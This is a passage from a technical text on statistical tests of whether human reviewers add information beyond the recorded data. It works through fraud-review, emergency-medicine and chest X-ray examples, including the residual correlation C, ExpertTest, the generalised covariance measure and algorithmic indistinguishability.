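Emergency-room data show how easily a residual can mislead. Alur and colleagues grouped 2,893 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding by the nine inputs of the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, and within some groups the physicians' decisions to admit still correlated with the patients' outcomes. They call this suggestive evidence of information beyond the nine inputs. It is weaker evidence of information beyond the health record, which contains much more. The score also converts measurements into coarse categories, so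 two patients with the same coded haemoglobin can have different haemoglobin levels on file. A physician who reads the exact level has an advantage over the score, but a better model could use that level too.

The analyst can look for omitted inputs by checking whether each stored field that the baseline ignores predicts both residuals. A field that predicts only one of them cannot by itself be the source of C. It is safer to build X from all the fields on the reviewer's screen, with every value unrounded, and to remove fields only for a stated reason.

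### A recorded input with errors in it

Suppose the file contains a customer's self-reported income, but the reviewer has read the payslips. Her judgment and the outcome both depend on the true income, so they will agree in ways the recorded figure cannot fully explain.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show that controlling for an imprecise measure can leave a spurious correlation. They simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, as it should. But when they instead controlled for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40 (40% of their variance came from the true temperature), a correlation of 0.33 remained. In 10,000 repetitions, they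 found a spurious correlation 92% of the time.

The same thing happens in the linear example without U. Let T be true income, with Y = T + e and H = 0.5T + n, where T, e and n each have variance 1. If the recorded income has a reliability of 0.8, a fifth of the variance in T remains after the analyst accounts for it. The residuals then have a covariance of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and

C = 0.1/√(1.2 × 1.05) = 0.09

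At a reliability of 0.5, C would be 0.19. Westfall and Yarkoni point out that a larger sample only makes analysts more confident in the mistaken conclusion. An analyst with 1,000 cases has about an 80% chance of declaring a C of 0.09 statistically significant, and an analyst with 10,000 cases is almost certain to.

The reviewer does have private information, because true income is not on file, and a company with only the self-reported figure would predict better by using her judgment. Likewise, someone with only heat ratings would predict pool deaths better by also looking at ice cream sales. But it is a mistake to call the reviewer's contribution expertise, since a payroll feed would supply the same information, probably at lower cost.

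If the reviewer sees only the same faulty figure that the model uses, the error does not create a residual correlation, so the analyst should first find out what the reviewer looked at. If she had a better source, the company can verify the field for a random sample of cases and measure how much C falls when the baseline uses the verified values. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat the true value as an unobserved variable and allow for error in measuring it. An analyst who does not know the field's reliability can use such a model to calculate how unreliable it would have to be to explain all of C, and then judge whether that is plausible.

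### Inputs that the overseer wrote

The errors so far make the overseer look better informed or more expert than she is. When she fills in some of the recorded inputs herself, the analysis usually understates her contribution, because her information is already in the baseline and is counted as coming from the file.

Suppose that, in the linear example, the reviewer enters a concern code while on the phone, before she settles on a judgment. The code equals U plus noise of variance 1. If the analyst treats it as an ordinary input, C falls from 0.224 to 0.126. The baseline now explains 56.3% of the outcome's variance instead of 50%, and adding H raises this to 56.9%. Her code and H together add 6.9 percentage points to what the file would explain without them, but the residual analysis attributes only 0.7 to her.

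Overseers also leave traces in less obvious data fields. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) describe a finding that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts survived three years more often, on average, than patients with normal counts from tests at unusual hours. A doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is probably worried, and the time of the test reflects that worry even if the result is normal.

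To find out how well a model can predict outcomes from such traces, they trained neural networks on 42.9 million hospital admissions. The inputs were demographics, details available on arrival and first-day charges, which list what clinicians ordered but contain no test results. The table compares these networks with published models that used the full electronic record. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to one who did not, so 0.5 is chance.

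| Outcome | AUC with charges, no test results | AUC with the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suspect that models with such scores are picking up clinicians' judgments from the care they order. The comparison supports this only loosely, because their data came from 973 hospitals and the benchmark's from two, and many charges are for routine orders that reflect no particular suspicion. They also report that demographic and provider details, without any charges, captured most of the signal. Still, the results show that a model can predict nearly as well without any measurements of the patient's body as with a full file, so good predictions from X don't prove that the clinicians contributed little.

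The remedy is to label every field with the person or machine that created it and to fit the baseline twice, with and without the overseer's fields. With her fields included, the company can measure what her final verdict adds to everything already entered. The fit without them comes closer to measuring what the company would lose if she left, because those fields would then be empty.

### Inputs logged after the decision

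A late fraud flag makes the reviewer look redundant, but late fields can also make a useless reviewer look brilliant.

Suppose a reviewer tosses a coin to decide whether to stop each of 1,000 payments with the same recorded inputs, of which 100 are fraudulent. She stops 500 and releases 500, and each group contains 50 frauds, so her C is 0. Now suppose that every honest customer whose payment she stops complains, and the database has a field for complaints. The analyst includes that field in X without noticing that the complaints came after her decisions.

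All 450 complaints concern legitimate payments that she stopped. Among the 550 payments without a complaint, she stopped 50, all of them fraudulent, and released 500, of which 10% are fraudulent. Given the "recorded inputs", her verdict now appears to predict fraud very well, and C is 0.67. Whether there is a complaint depends on both her decision and whether the payment was fraudulent, so comparing payments with the same complaint status creates a relation between the two that was not there before.

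Two warning signs are a baseline that predicts implausibly well and a C that changes drastically when the analyst drops a single field. A snapshot of the file from the moment the review began would solve the problem, but old data may not allow one. In the hospital data that Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used, de-identification had made the order of events within a day unreliable, so they made every prediction at the end of the first day. That works for predicting what happens later in the stay, but it would not work for assessing a judgment that a physician made that morning, because the day's charges include orders that followed from that judgment. If the data has dates but no times, an analyst can exclude everything from the day of the decision and compare the result with the full version, though this risks also excluding things the overseer saw.

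### Outcome labels that depend on the verdict

Labels that partly copy the reviewer's verdict are harder to spot than labels that always copy it, since with full copying she is never wrong. Suppose the reviewer marks 150 of the 1,000 payments at random and stops them. Fifteen are fraudulent, the same 10% as among the rest. Investigators look into all 150, but in one out of five of the legitimate cases they cannot reach the customer and leave the payment labelled as fraud because she stopped it. This adds 27 false labels, so 28% of the payments she marked are recorded as fraudulent, compared with 10% of the others, and C is 0.19. The reviewer who really had private information about 1,000 identical transactions had a C of 0.28, so a default setting in the case-handling software can produce a C about two thirds as large as a good reviewer's.

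Breaking C down by the source of the label will usually reveal whether the reviewer's verdict influenced the label. If C is high where the verdict could have influenced the label and near zero where a bank or the customer supplied it, the agreement is probably artificial. The breakdown is not conclusive, because the two sets may also contain different kinds of fraud. A better test is to have someone who cannot see the reviewer's verdict determine the outcome again for a random sample of cases.

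In some organisations, the person who makes the judgment already usually isn't the one who decides the outcome. In the hospitals that Alur and colleagues studied, an emergency physician decides whether to admit a bleeding patient, and typically a gastrointestinal specialist decides later whether the patient needs an urgent procedure. Such a procedure counts as an adverse outcome, as does death within 30 days or readmission after an initial discharge. But the separation is incomplete, because only admitted patients can have a procedure in hospital and only discharged patients can be readmitted. The first restriction makes the physicians' decisions look more informative than they are, and the second makes them look less informative.

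If the overseer's action changes what happens to the case, and not merely its label, the records may be unable, even in principle, to show whether the overseer used private information. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, proves that data on inputs, actions and outcomes alone cannot show whether advisers use such information to direct their help where it works. The proof constructs two causal models that generate identical data, only one of which includes this targeting. The study uses the advisers' written logs of their dealings with students to supply the missing evidence.

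### An AI system trained on past overseers

Many AI systems learn from people's decisions in earlier cases. The AI output then incorporates the reviewers' way of reading the file, so reviewers look redundant when their decisions are compared with it.

A reviewer might beat an additive model by noticing that fraud is common when exactly one of the device and the delivery address is new. If the company then trains a richer model on her past verdicts, the new scores will reflect that pattern. Her verdicts will add nothing to those scores, even though she knows as much as before and the model learned the pattern from her.

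Her private information about the current case does not enter the model this way, because the model still receives only X. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes learning from experts' decisions where they are consistent, meaning the recorded inputs predict them with near certainty. The paper notes that these decisions cannot depend much on anything unrecorded. In child welfare screening, one of its settings, call workers hear things on the phone that the algorithm never receives. If what a caller says changes the decision, decisions in cases with the same X will differ, and the method will not treat those cases as consistent.

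Private information from earlier cases can still get into a model trained on reviewers' decisions. If reviewers learned by phone last year that a merchant was a front for fraud and stopped its payments, the model will give that merchant's payments high scores. What the reviewers learned is now available to anyone who has the merchant's name.

If C drops whenever the company retrains the system on new verdicts, while the reviewers' accuracy stays the same, this suggests that the baseline is learning what the reviewers know. The analyst should find out what labels the developers used and fit a separate baseline to independently confirmed outcomes. That baseline shows what the file can predict without training on the reviewers' verdicts, though it will still include the merchant pattern if the outcomes reveal the fraud. When deciding whether to keep the reviewers, the company also has to consider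 where its next training labels would come from.

### Too few cases per judge

Lens model researchers usually fit a separate regression for each judge, an approach that *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* still describes as conventional. These regressions are often based on few judgments. In a quarter of the task environments that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, each judge made about 25 or fewer. With 25 cases and seven cues, overfitting alone accounts for 29% of the variance on average, and chance moves a judge's C by about 0.24 in either direction.

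Badly estimated regression weights also lower G, the correlation between the predicted outcome and the predicted judgment, because both predictions use them. Even a judge who weights the cues in the way that best predicts the outcome may get a mediocre G.

In *Hierarchical Extension of the Brunswik Lens Model*, Leipold, Schnuerch and Bröder propose fitting one model to all the judges together. A hierarchical model assumes that judges' cue weights vary around a common average, and it pulls each person's estimates towards that average, more strongly when the person has few cases. In simulations, this recovered the true G more accurately than separate regressions for each judge, especially when the analyst had omitted cues. They also reanalysed five datasets in which people predicted what they would remember. The two methods' estimates of G differed mainly because of the pull towards the average,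 which suggests that the separate regressions had overfitted and that people match the cues better than earlier estimates implied.

The preprint *Unbiasing the Measurement of Judgment Accuracy* extends the critique to omitted interactions and wrongly specified curves, and finds that the conventional G can severely bias conclusions under plausible conditions. For teachers' judgments, *a more comprehensive more reliable multilevel approach* likewise reports that a joint model gives more accurate individual estimates than calculating them person by person. Most of this support comes from simulations, in which the researchers choose the true values, so it is strongest where real judges resemble the simulated ones.

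There is a simpler partial solution for an overseer's C. One good model is enough to remove the false correlation, so the company can fit the outcome model on all its transactions and use it for every reviewer, even one with only 60 cases. Her C will still be imprecise, but it won't depend on a seven-cue regression fitted to 60 judgments. A hierarchical model could then combine the reviewers' results, but its estimates can be worse for unusual reviewers. For example, if only one reviewer on the team speaks the customers' language, and she has few cases, the model will pull her estimate towards those of colleagues who lack her information.

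### Why the residual shrinks as more is recorded

When a company starts recording a new field, the best prediction of the reviewer's judgment can only improve or stay the same, so the residual cannot grow. If the new field contains some previously private information, the residuals of her judgment and of the outcome also have less in common.

Undorf, Navarro-Báez and Bröder (2022) observed this directly in *You don't know what this means to me*. Participants judged how likely they were to remember various items. In one experiment the researchers made randomly chosen items personally significant, and in another they asked participants how significant the items were. Significance raised both the judgments and actual memory. C fell when the researchers added significance to the lens model as a predictor, but not when they added familiarity from a previous encounter. At least part of C had therefore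 come from a specific fact missing from the model, the item's personal significance.

C is a ratio, so it can also rise when a company records more. Suppose that two thirds of the outcome's noise in the linear example becomes a recorded input that the reviewer ignores. The outcome's residual variance falls from 1 to 0.5 and C rises from 0.224 to 0.316, but her judgment still adds 2.5 percentage points to R². The gain in R² is therefore the better measure for comparing years in which the recorded inputs differ.

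Economists have a similar problem with the Solow residual, named after Robert Solow. Growth accounting subtracts from an economy's growth the part that its inputs explain, and often reads the remainder as technical progress:

residual = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

Here α is capital's share of income. If α is a third and output grows by 3% a year, capital by 3% and hours of work by 1%, the residual is about 1.3%. Now suppose a statistician also counts workers' rising education, which adds 0.6% a year to effective labour. Output growth is unchanged, but the residual falls to about 0.9% because part of what had looked like technological progress was unmeasured education.

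The Solow residual is more like H − Ĥ than like C because it includes any error in measuring output or capital. When a new column in the data lowers either residual, credit shifts to the recorded inputs even though people did nothing differently. For example, if the payments company adds a field for "customer hesitated on the phone", the reviewer's C will fall even though someone still has to phone the customer.

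## Testing for information that no model of the recorded inputs could supply

An analyst who refits the baseline with richer and richer models can never be sure that the next one wouldn't remove what is left of the residual correlation. A test of conditional independence compares cases with the same recorded inputs instead, so the analyst does not have to name a model at all. The null hypothesis, which the analyst tries to reject, is that the reviewer has nothing to add:

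Y ⊥ H | X

Under this hypothesis, among payments with the same recorded inputs, the ones she marks are exactly as likely to be fraudulent as the ones she passes.

If the hypothesis is rejected, no algorithm limited to X can separate payments as her marks do, because it must give two payments with the same X the same output. This conclusion requires that she did not affect the outcome, since a reviewer whose actions change the outcome can look informed even if she decides at random. Failing to reject the hypothesis proves much less, because the data may contain too few cases to reject it.

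### Swapping judgments within pairs

ExpertTest, the procedure from *Auditing for Human Expertise*, depends on a simple fact about pairs. Take two payments with the same recorded inputs, of which the reviewer marked one. If the null hypothesis is true, she was equally likely to mark the other, whichever of them turned out to be fraudulent. Swapping her two judgments should then make her look no worse on average. The test has five steps:

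1. Choose L pairs of cases. Take the two most similar cases first, then the two most similar of those remaining, and so on.
2. Compute the overseer's loss on these cases, such as the number of wrong verdicts or the mean squared error.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two judgments and leave the inputs and outcomes where they are. Compute the loss again.
4. Repeat step 3 K times, starting from the original data each time.
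5. Find the share of the K shuffled datasets in which the loss is lower than the real one, breaking ties at random. This share is effectively the p-value, the probability that she would do this well if her judgments contained nothing beyond X.

The 1,000 transactions with identical recorded inputs make 500 pairs. A swap changes the number of errors only if the two payments differ both in her verdict and in the outcome. Random pairing will give about 36 pairs in which she marked the fraud and passed the honest payment, and about 6 in which she did the reverse. Swapping one of the 36 creates a missed fraud and a wrongful stop, and swapping one of the 6 removes one of each. Coin tosses would produce such a lopsided split with a probability of around one in a million.

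When verdicts are yes or no, every swap that changes the number of errors adds or removes one missed fraud and one wrongful stop, so the p-value does not depend on how much worse one is than the other. But the test is one-sided, so a reviewer who is reliably wrong gets a p-value near 1, even though her verdicts are as informative as those of a reviewer who is reliably right.

The two payments in a pair should also have reached reviewers in the same way. Suppose the stricter reviewers work at night, fraud is more common at night, and X doesn't include the time of day. A marked payment is then more likely to have come in at night, and so to be fraudulent, even if the reviewer noticed nothing about it. Pairing payments only within the same reviewer's shift prevents this.

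### How many pairs to use

Few cases in real data are identical, so ExpertTest usually has to pair cases that are only similar. Alur and colleagues prove that the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis is at most the chosen significance level, plus 1/(K + 1), plus an allowance for imperfect pairs. Increasing K shrinks the second term and requires only more computing.

The allowance for imperfect pairs is harder to control. In a pair of identical cases, the two ways of assigning the judgments are equally likely under the null hypothesis, so a fair coin is the right way to shuffle them. If one payment is slightly larger than the other, the reviewer may have been slightly more likely to mark it, and the right coin would be biased. Let ε be the largest such bias among the pairs, meaning the distance of the true probability from one half. The allowance is then

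1 − (1 − ε)^L

This is never more than L times ε. With 100 pairs and a bias of 0.001, it is 0.095, so a test at the 5% level could give false alarms almost 15% of the time. That is a worst case, but the analyst cannot calculate ε without knowing how the reviewer judges.

More pairs give the test more power to detect private information, but the added pairs are less closely matched, which raises the risk of false alarms. Alur and colleagues simulated both effects. They first gave an expert a 70% chance of putting each pair in the right order. The test detected this expertise about half the time with 20 pairs and about 80% of the time with 40, and further pairs soon added little. They then simulated 500 cases with three continuous inputs and an expert who knew nothing beyond those inputs. The false-alarm rate rose steeply with the number of pairs and reached 100% when the test used all 250.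 False alarms occur because the case with the higher inputs in a poorly matched pair tends to have both the higher outcome and the higher judgment, so swapping the judgments makes even an expert with no private information look worse.

Matching cases gets harder with each added input. With continuous inputs, halving the typical distance between paired cases takes about 8 times as many cases if there are three inputs, and about 512 times as many if there are nine. Alur and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate approaches the chosen level as the data grow, assuming that the number of pairs grows more slowly than n^(1/d), where n is the number of cases and d the number of inputs. They also assume that the expert's judgments have similar distributions for similar cases. This is plausible for a reviewer with two minutes per payment, because she is unlikely to treat £412 differently from £413.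 They don't need to assume the same about the outcomes.

### Emergency physicians and a risk score

Alur and colleagues applied ExpertTest to 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who came to one of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. X was the nine coded inputs of the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, H was the physician's decision to admit or discharge, and Y was whether the patient had an adverse outcome. About 42% of patients did.

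By accuracy, the physicians did badly. The table compares them with rules that admit every patient above a given score.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Adverse outcomes admitted | Others discharged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 0.55 | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 0.79 | 73% | 84% |

A threshold of 7 gives the highest accuracy, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who had an adverse outcome. Discharging everybody would have been right 58% of the time, which is also more often than the physicians were. The physicians were evidently trying to avoid dangerous discharges, but accuracy weights those errors the same as any others.

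ExpertTest instead checks whether they could tell apart patients whose nine inputs were the same. In tests with up to 1,000 pairs of patients, both patients in every pair had identical inputs. In the test with 1,808 pairs, the most the data allowed, 265 pairs were not exact matches. The p-values come from 1,000 shuffled datasets.

| Pairs | p-value | Swaps that add errors | Swaps that remove errors |
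|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.061 | 5 | 1 |
| 250 | 0.003 | 12 | 1 |
| 500 | below 0.001 | 21 | 2 |
| 1,000 | below 0.001 | 42 | 2 |
| 1,808 | below 0.001 | 66 | 4 |

The first row is small enough to work out by hand. Only six of the 100 pairs matter, and six coins can fall in 2⁶ = 64 equally likely ways. The shuffled physicians beat the real ones in just one of these, when the coins swap the single pair that the real physicians got wrong and leave the other five alone. They tie in six: when nothing is swapped, or when the coins swap the wrong pair together with one of the five right ones. Counting each tie as half gives

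(1 + 6/2) / 64 = 4/64 = 0.0625

which is very close to the simulated 0.061. A stricter analyst could count every tie against the physicians and get 7/64, or 0.11. At 250 pairs, the same calculation gives about 0.0009 with ties counted as half and 0.0017 with ties counted in full. The published 0.003 is higher because only two or three of the 1,000 random datasets determine it. None of these choices affects the conclusion at 250 pairs or more.

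With 1,000 pairs, only 44 could reveal a difference, and the physicians made the better choice in 42 of them. Few pairs were useful because 86% of patients were admitted, so most pairs contain two admissions. A company whose reviewers approve nearly everything would have the same problem. If about one pair in 23 were useful, it would need about 900 pairs to get the 40 useful ones that gave 80% power in the simulation.

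The score converts its four continuous inputs, including haemoglobin and blood pressure, into coarse categories, so the physicians might have gained their advantage just by reading the exact measurements. Alur and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the original values. No two patients were now identical, but the differences in the closest 1,000 pairs were very small, and 36 swaps added errors while 6 removed them. Coarse coding therefore seems unlikely to explain the result. The rest of the health record still could, because X did not include it in either version of the test.

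Whether the physicians had seen the score matters little here, because the score is a function of the nine inputs. Two patients with the same inputs have the same score, so copying it cannot help a physician distinguish them.

*Discretion in the Loop* applied a slightly modified ExpertTest to college advisers at Georgia State University, who logged their actions at each meeting from a list of 20 interventions. For five of these, the advisers' choice was related to students' later results at the 5% level, after accounting for the information available to an algorithm. Chance alone would produce about one such finding in 20 tests. But advisers intervene to change results, so passing the test is necessary but not sufficient to show this kind of expertise.

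### Cases that look the same to a class of models

ExpertTest pools all its pairs, so a low p-value does not show which patients the physicians knew more about. Testing each group of identical patients separately could show this, but small groups make it difficult. In the 2024 paper by Alur and colleagues, the 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups, averaging just over four patients each. In a group of four with two admissions and two adverse outcomes, a physician would get all four right by luck one time in six. Testing 669 groups also requires a much stricter significance level, 0.05/669 or about 0.00007, to keep false alarms rare. Even a physician who made no mistakes, in a group split as evenly as possible between the two outcomes, could not reach that level with fewer than 17 patients.

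Grouping patients by their risk score gives far larger groups. The physicians' decisions were related to outcomes for most values of the score, but this proves only that the decisions contained information that this particular score lacked.

Algorithmic indistinguishability is a compromise between the two. The analyst first chooses a class F of models, such as all small decision trees, and then looks for groups of cases within which no model in F is of much use. Formally, a set S of possible inputs is α-indistinguishable if, for every model f in F,

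|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

The covariance measures how much the model's predictions and the outcomes rise and fall together within the group, and α is a small tolerance. The members of S can have quite different inputs, as long as no model in the class can use the differences to predict the outcome.

The earlier example with two fields shows how the choice of model class matters. Fraud runs at 10% when exactly one of the device and the delivery address is new, and at 2% otherwise. Any model that adds up separate contributions from the two fields has zero covariance with fraud, so additive models can't distinguish payments by their fraud risk. The reviewer's marks, which pick out the payments with exactly one new field, have a covariance of 0.02 with fraud. Once the class allows the fields to interact, its models can separate the 10% group from the 2% group. The reviewer's verdict never varies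 within either group, so she adds nothing.

Alur and colleagues prove that, within an indistinguishable group, a straight-line prediction from the expert's judgment H has a mean squared error lower than that of every model in the class by at least

4 × Cov(Y, H)² − 2α

where the covariance is the one within the group. The proof is short. Because no model in the class has a covariance above α with the outcome, none can bring the mean squared error more than 2α below the outcome's variance. A straight line in H lowers it by Cov(Y, H)² divided by the variance of H, and a judgment between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4.

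For the 1,000 identical transactions, α is zero because every model gives them all the same prediction. The covariance between the reviewer's marks and fraud is 0.045 − 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.03, so the theorem guarantees that mean squared error will fall by at least 0.0036. It actually falls by about twice that, from 0.090 to 0.083, because the variance of her marks is about half the maximum.

For the emergency patients, F was the class of regression trees at most three levels deep, which could use the nine inputs and the score. Alur and colleagues used a boosting algorithm, which builds a predictor from many small trees, until no tree in the class could improve it much at any level of predicted risk. Grouping patients by predicted risk then gave 7 groups instead of 669. In 724 patients held out from the fitting, physicians' decisions were still related to outcomes within these groups, most usefully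 in the fourth.

This result covers infinitely many models, but only shallow trees, so a deeper tree might still match the physicians. A second theorem can sometimes support a stronger claim. If F consists of yes-or-no models and one of them accounts for everything the expert contributes in a group, the covariance between her judgment and the outcome is at most √(α/2). A larger covariance therefore rules out every model in F as a full substitute for the expert. This threshold is hard to exceed, since a covariance of 0.03 is conclusive only if α is below 0.0018. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be able to verify from data that their groups meet the definition.

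The improvement in prediction was also small. On the 724 patients, the mean squared error was 0.136 with the physicians' decisions and 0.144 without them, and the difference was not statistically significant. Because both predictions were for the same patients, comparing errors patient by patient might have been more sensitive than comparing two separate confidence intervals. The small improvement is consistent with ExpertTest's tiny p-values. A p-value measures how hard it is to explain the physicians' choices by luck, and even a small amount of information can produce a tiny one.

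The groups are most useful for deciding which cases need a person. In the group with the highest predicted risk, the physicians admitted every patient, so a rule could have made those decisions with the same results. Alur and colleagues describe a policy that consults the physician only in the fourth group and automates 86% of decisions. It would admit 97.4% of patients with adverse outcomes and reduce unnecessary admissions from 77.0% to 53.6% of patients without them. They warn against using it because, under guidelines, such rules should catch at least 99% of patients with adverse outcomes.

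### Averaging products of residuals

With forty fields and continuous amounts, good pairs are scarce, and a test based on regression is usually more practical. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, propose one that starts from the two residuals already needed for C. For each case i, multiply them:

Rᵢ = (Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ) × (Hᵢ − Ĥᵢ)

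The payment that the reviewer rated 0.18 above her predicted judgment, and which proved fraudulent when the model gave it a 10% chance, has a product of 0.18 × 0.90 = 0.162. If the null hypothesis is true and the models are good, such products average out to about zero. The generalised covariance measure compares their average with its sampling error:

T = √n × (average of R) / (standard deviation of R)

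In large samples, T is then approximately standard normal, so a value above about 2 or below about −2 is significant at the 5% level. For the 1,000 identical transactions, the products average 0.03 and have a standard deviation of 0.165, which makes T about 5.7.

C has the same numerator, but its denominator is the product of the two residuals' standard deviations. This matters for significance tests when some cases are harder than others for both the reviewer and the model. Shah and Peters give an example in which each residual is independent noise multiplied by the same recorded input. The null hypothesis is true and the residuals are uncorrelated, but both tend to be large in the same cases. The variance of their product is then three times what the usual correlation test assumes, so that test would give a false alarm about 26% of the time at the 5% level. The rule that chance moves C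 by about 1/√n has the same weakness. T avoids it by dividing by the standard deviation of the products.

The models need not be perfect. Shah and Peters require, roughly, that the product of the two models' mean squared errors in estimating the true averages shrink faster than 1/n. With 10,000 cases and residuals scaled to a standard deviation of 1, two equally good models should have typical errors well below 0.1. If one model is much better, the other can be worse. One good model is enough to remove a false residual correlation because the bias comes from the product of the two models' errors.

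Shah and Peters usually recommend fitting the models and computing the residuals on the same cases, because they expect this to control false alarms better than splitting the sample. This advice assumes that the regression methods do not reproduce noise. A tree that fits every outcome exactly violates this condition because its estimation errors do not shrink as the sample grows. Cross-fitting is safer for methods that can overfit this badly.

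The measure can also miss information because it averages over the whole file. In the earlier example, customers who sound hurried tend to be fraudsters when they pay a new payee and honest when they book travel. If the reviewer marks every hurried customer, the covariance between her marks and fraud could be +0.03 for half of the payments and −0.03 for the other half. The average would then be zero and the test would detect nothing, even though X includes the merchant type. ExpertTest would also miss this information, because the swaps that add errors and the swaps that remove them would cancel out.

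One remedy is to multiply each product by a weight that depends on X. With a weight of +1 for new payees and −1 for travel, the average in this example becomes 0.03. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) describes this weighted measure and shows that it is nearly a special case of kernel tests, which check a large family of weights at once, along with curved relations between the residuals. The paper also reports that choosing the weighting well is necessary for detecting dependence but tends to produce more false alarms, which come mainly from errors in the underlying regressions.

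### Why every test needs an assumption

Shah and Peters prove that if X is continuous, no useful test can avoid assumptions about how Y and H depend on X. Suppose a test keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% or less for every possible distribution in which the null hypothesis is true. When the null hypothesis is false, that test rejects it no more often than random rejection 5% of the time would, no matter how strong the dependence or how many cases there are.

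He and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example. Suppose a recorded input has many decimal places, and both the outcome and the reviewer's judgment equal its thirtieth decimal digit plus independent noise. The outcome and the judgment will be strongly related, and the recorded input will seem not to explain why. An analyst would conclude that the reviewer has private information, but everything her judgment reveals about the outcome is already in the thirtieth digit, which the analyst did not examine.

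Shah and Peters turn this idea into a proof. They start with any situation in which the reviewer has private information, then alter the data very slightly by writing her judgment into the distant digits of X. X now determines her judgment almost completely, so the null hypothesis is true. But the values have barely changed, so the test will give nearly the same result as before. If it rejected the null hypothesis more than 5% of the time on the original data, it will do the same on the altered data, exceeding the 5% limit on false alarms.

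Reviewers don't base their verdicts on the thirtieth decimal of an amount, and He and colleagues doubt that such constructions explain why these tests fail in practice. But ordinary complexity can have the same effect. Shah and Peters simulated outcomes and judgments that both followed the same wavy function of X. With 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cases, they could always find a curve wavy enough to make their own test reject a true null hypothesis too often. More data let the regressions fit more complicated curves, but some curves are still too complicated to fit at any sample size.

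The proof does not apply when X takes only a limited number of values, because the analyst can then compare cases with exactly the same X. The emergency-room results at up to 1,000 pairs come from such comparisons, so they do not depend on any assumption about similar patients. The proof also does not apply if the analyst already knows how H is distributed for each value of X. A company rarely knows this, but it could estimate the distribution more accurately by including the reviewer's judgments on payments whose outcomes are still unknown, which often far outnumber those with known outcomes.

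### Choosing a test

The right test depends mainly on how many exact matches the file contains and on what the company wants to decide.

| Data or purpose | Test | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A few coarse fields, with many exact matches | ExpertTest on identical pairs | Too few pairs that differ in both judgment and outcome |
| Comparison with the AI output alone | ExpertTest on pairs with the same score | A better model of the same file could remove the result |
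| Many fields or continuous values, with thousands of cases | Generalised covariance measure | Both models miss the same pattern |
| A judgment that may help in some cases and mislead in others | Weighted measure or kernel test | More false alarms |
| Deciding which cases to send to a person | Indistinguishable groups | The result covers only the chosen class of models |

A payments company with forty fields and 50,000 reviewed transactions would probably start with the generalised covariance measure, using flexible models for both regressions. ExpertTest would pair transactions that are not really alike if it matched on all forty fields. Matching on the AI score alone would easily produce close pairs, and would test whether the reviewer adds anything to the existing system. The company should choose the test, the fields and the number of pairs before looking at any p-values, because an analyst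 who tries five tests and reports the lowest p-value will far too often find private information that isn't there.

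## Measuring the residual when the record is text or images

If a payments company starts recording its reviewers' phone calls, a customer's hesitation becomes part of the recorded inputs, X, and is no longer the reviewer's private information, even if none of the company's models can detect it. Likewise, a radiologist who reads a scan, or an engineer who reads the full log of an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps) before approving its work, may perceive nothing that is missing from the record.

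When overseers see only the recorded file X, their judgment H is a function of X plus noise unrelated to the outcome Y, so the null hypothesis Y ⊥ H | X is true almost by definition. A residual correlation can still appear if the models that produce the predictions Ŷ and Ĥ extract less from the file than the overseer does. The correlation then measures what current models miss in the file, rather than information the overseer has from elsewhere. A company can't replace a reviewer who has such private information without collecting new data, but next year's model may be able to replace one who is only better at listening to recordings.

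No two recordings or scans are identical, so exact matching is impossible. Images can instead be paired by their embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a neural network converts them, but a radiologist may consider those pairs poorly matched, and poor matches cause false alarms in ExpertTest. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared 18 public models with a radiologist on 300 sets of three chest X-rays. The radiologist chose which of two films was clinically more similar to the third, and the models chose by the distance between embeddings. The models agreed with the radiologist 43% to 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. A second radiologist agreed with the first on 73 of the 100 sets that both judged.

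### Chest X-rays that eight models could not tell apart

Another approach is to group cases by the models' own answers. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) does this with chest X-rays. The models were eight entries from a public competition's leaderboard, trained on 224,316 films from 65,240 patients. The test set was 500 other films. The majority vote of five radiologists served as the truth, and three more radiologists, who saw only the film, acted as overseers. The main analysis concerns atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Across all 500 films, the three radiologists and the eight models performed about equally well.

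Each film has eight yes-or-no answers, one per model. A clustering algorithm, which needed no new training, sorted the films into two groups by the similarity of their answers. In one group of 148 films (29.6% of the total), every model answered yes for every film, so the films are indistinguishable to this class of models in the strictest sense (α = 0). The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had atelectasis and 42 did not.

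| Reader | Cleared correctly, of 42 | Missed, of 106 | Right answers | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 0 | 0 | 72% | 0 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 72% | 0.28 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 66% | 0.19 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 72% | 0.19 |

The last column is also the residual correlation C, measured against these eight models, because the models' answers do not vary within the group. With 148 films, chance alone would usually produce a value below about 0.16. Half of the films that the first radiologist cleared showed no atelectasis, compared with 21% of those the radiologist marked.

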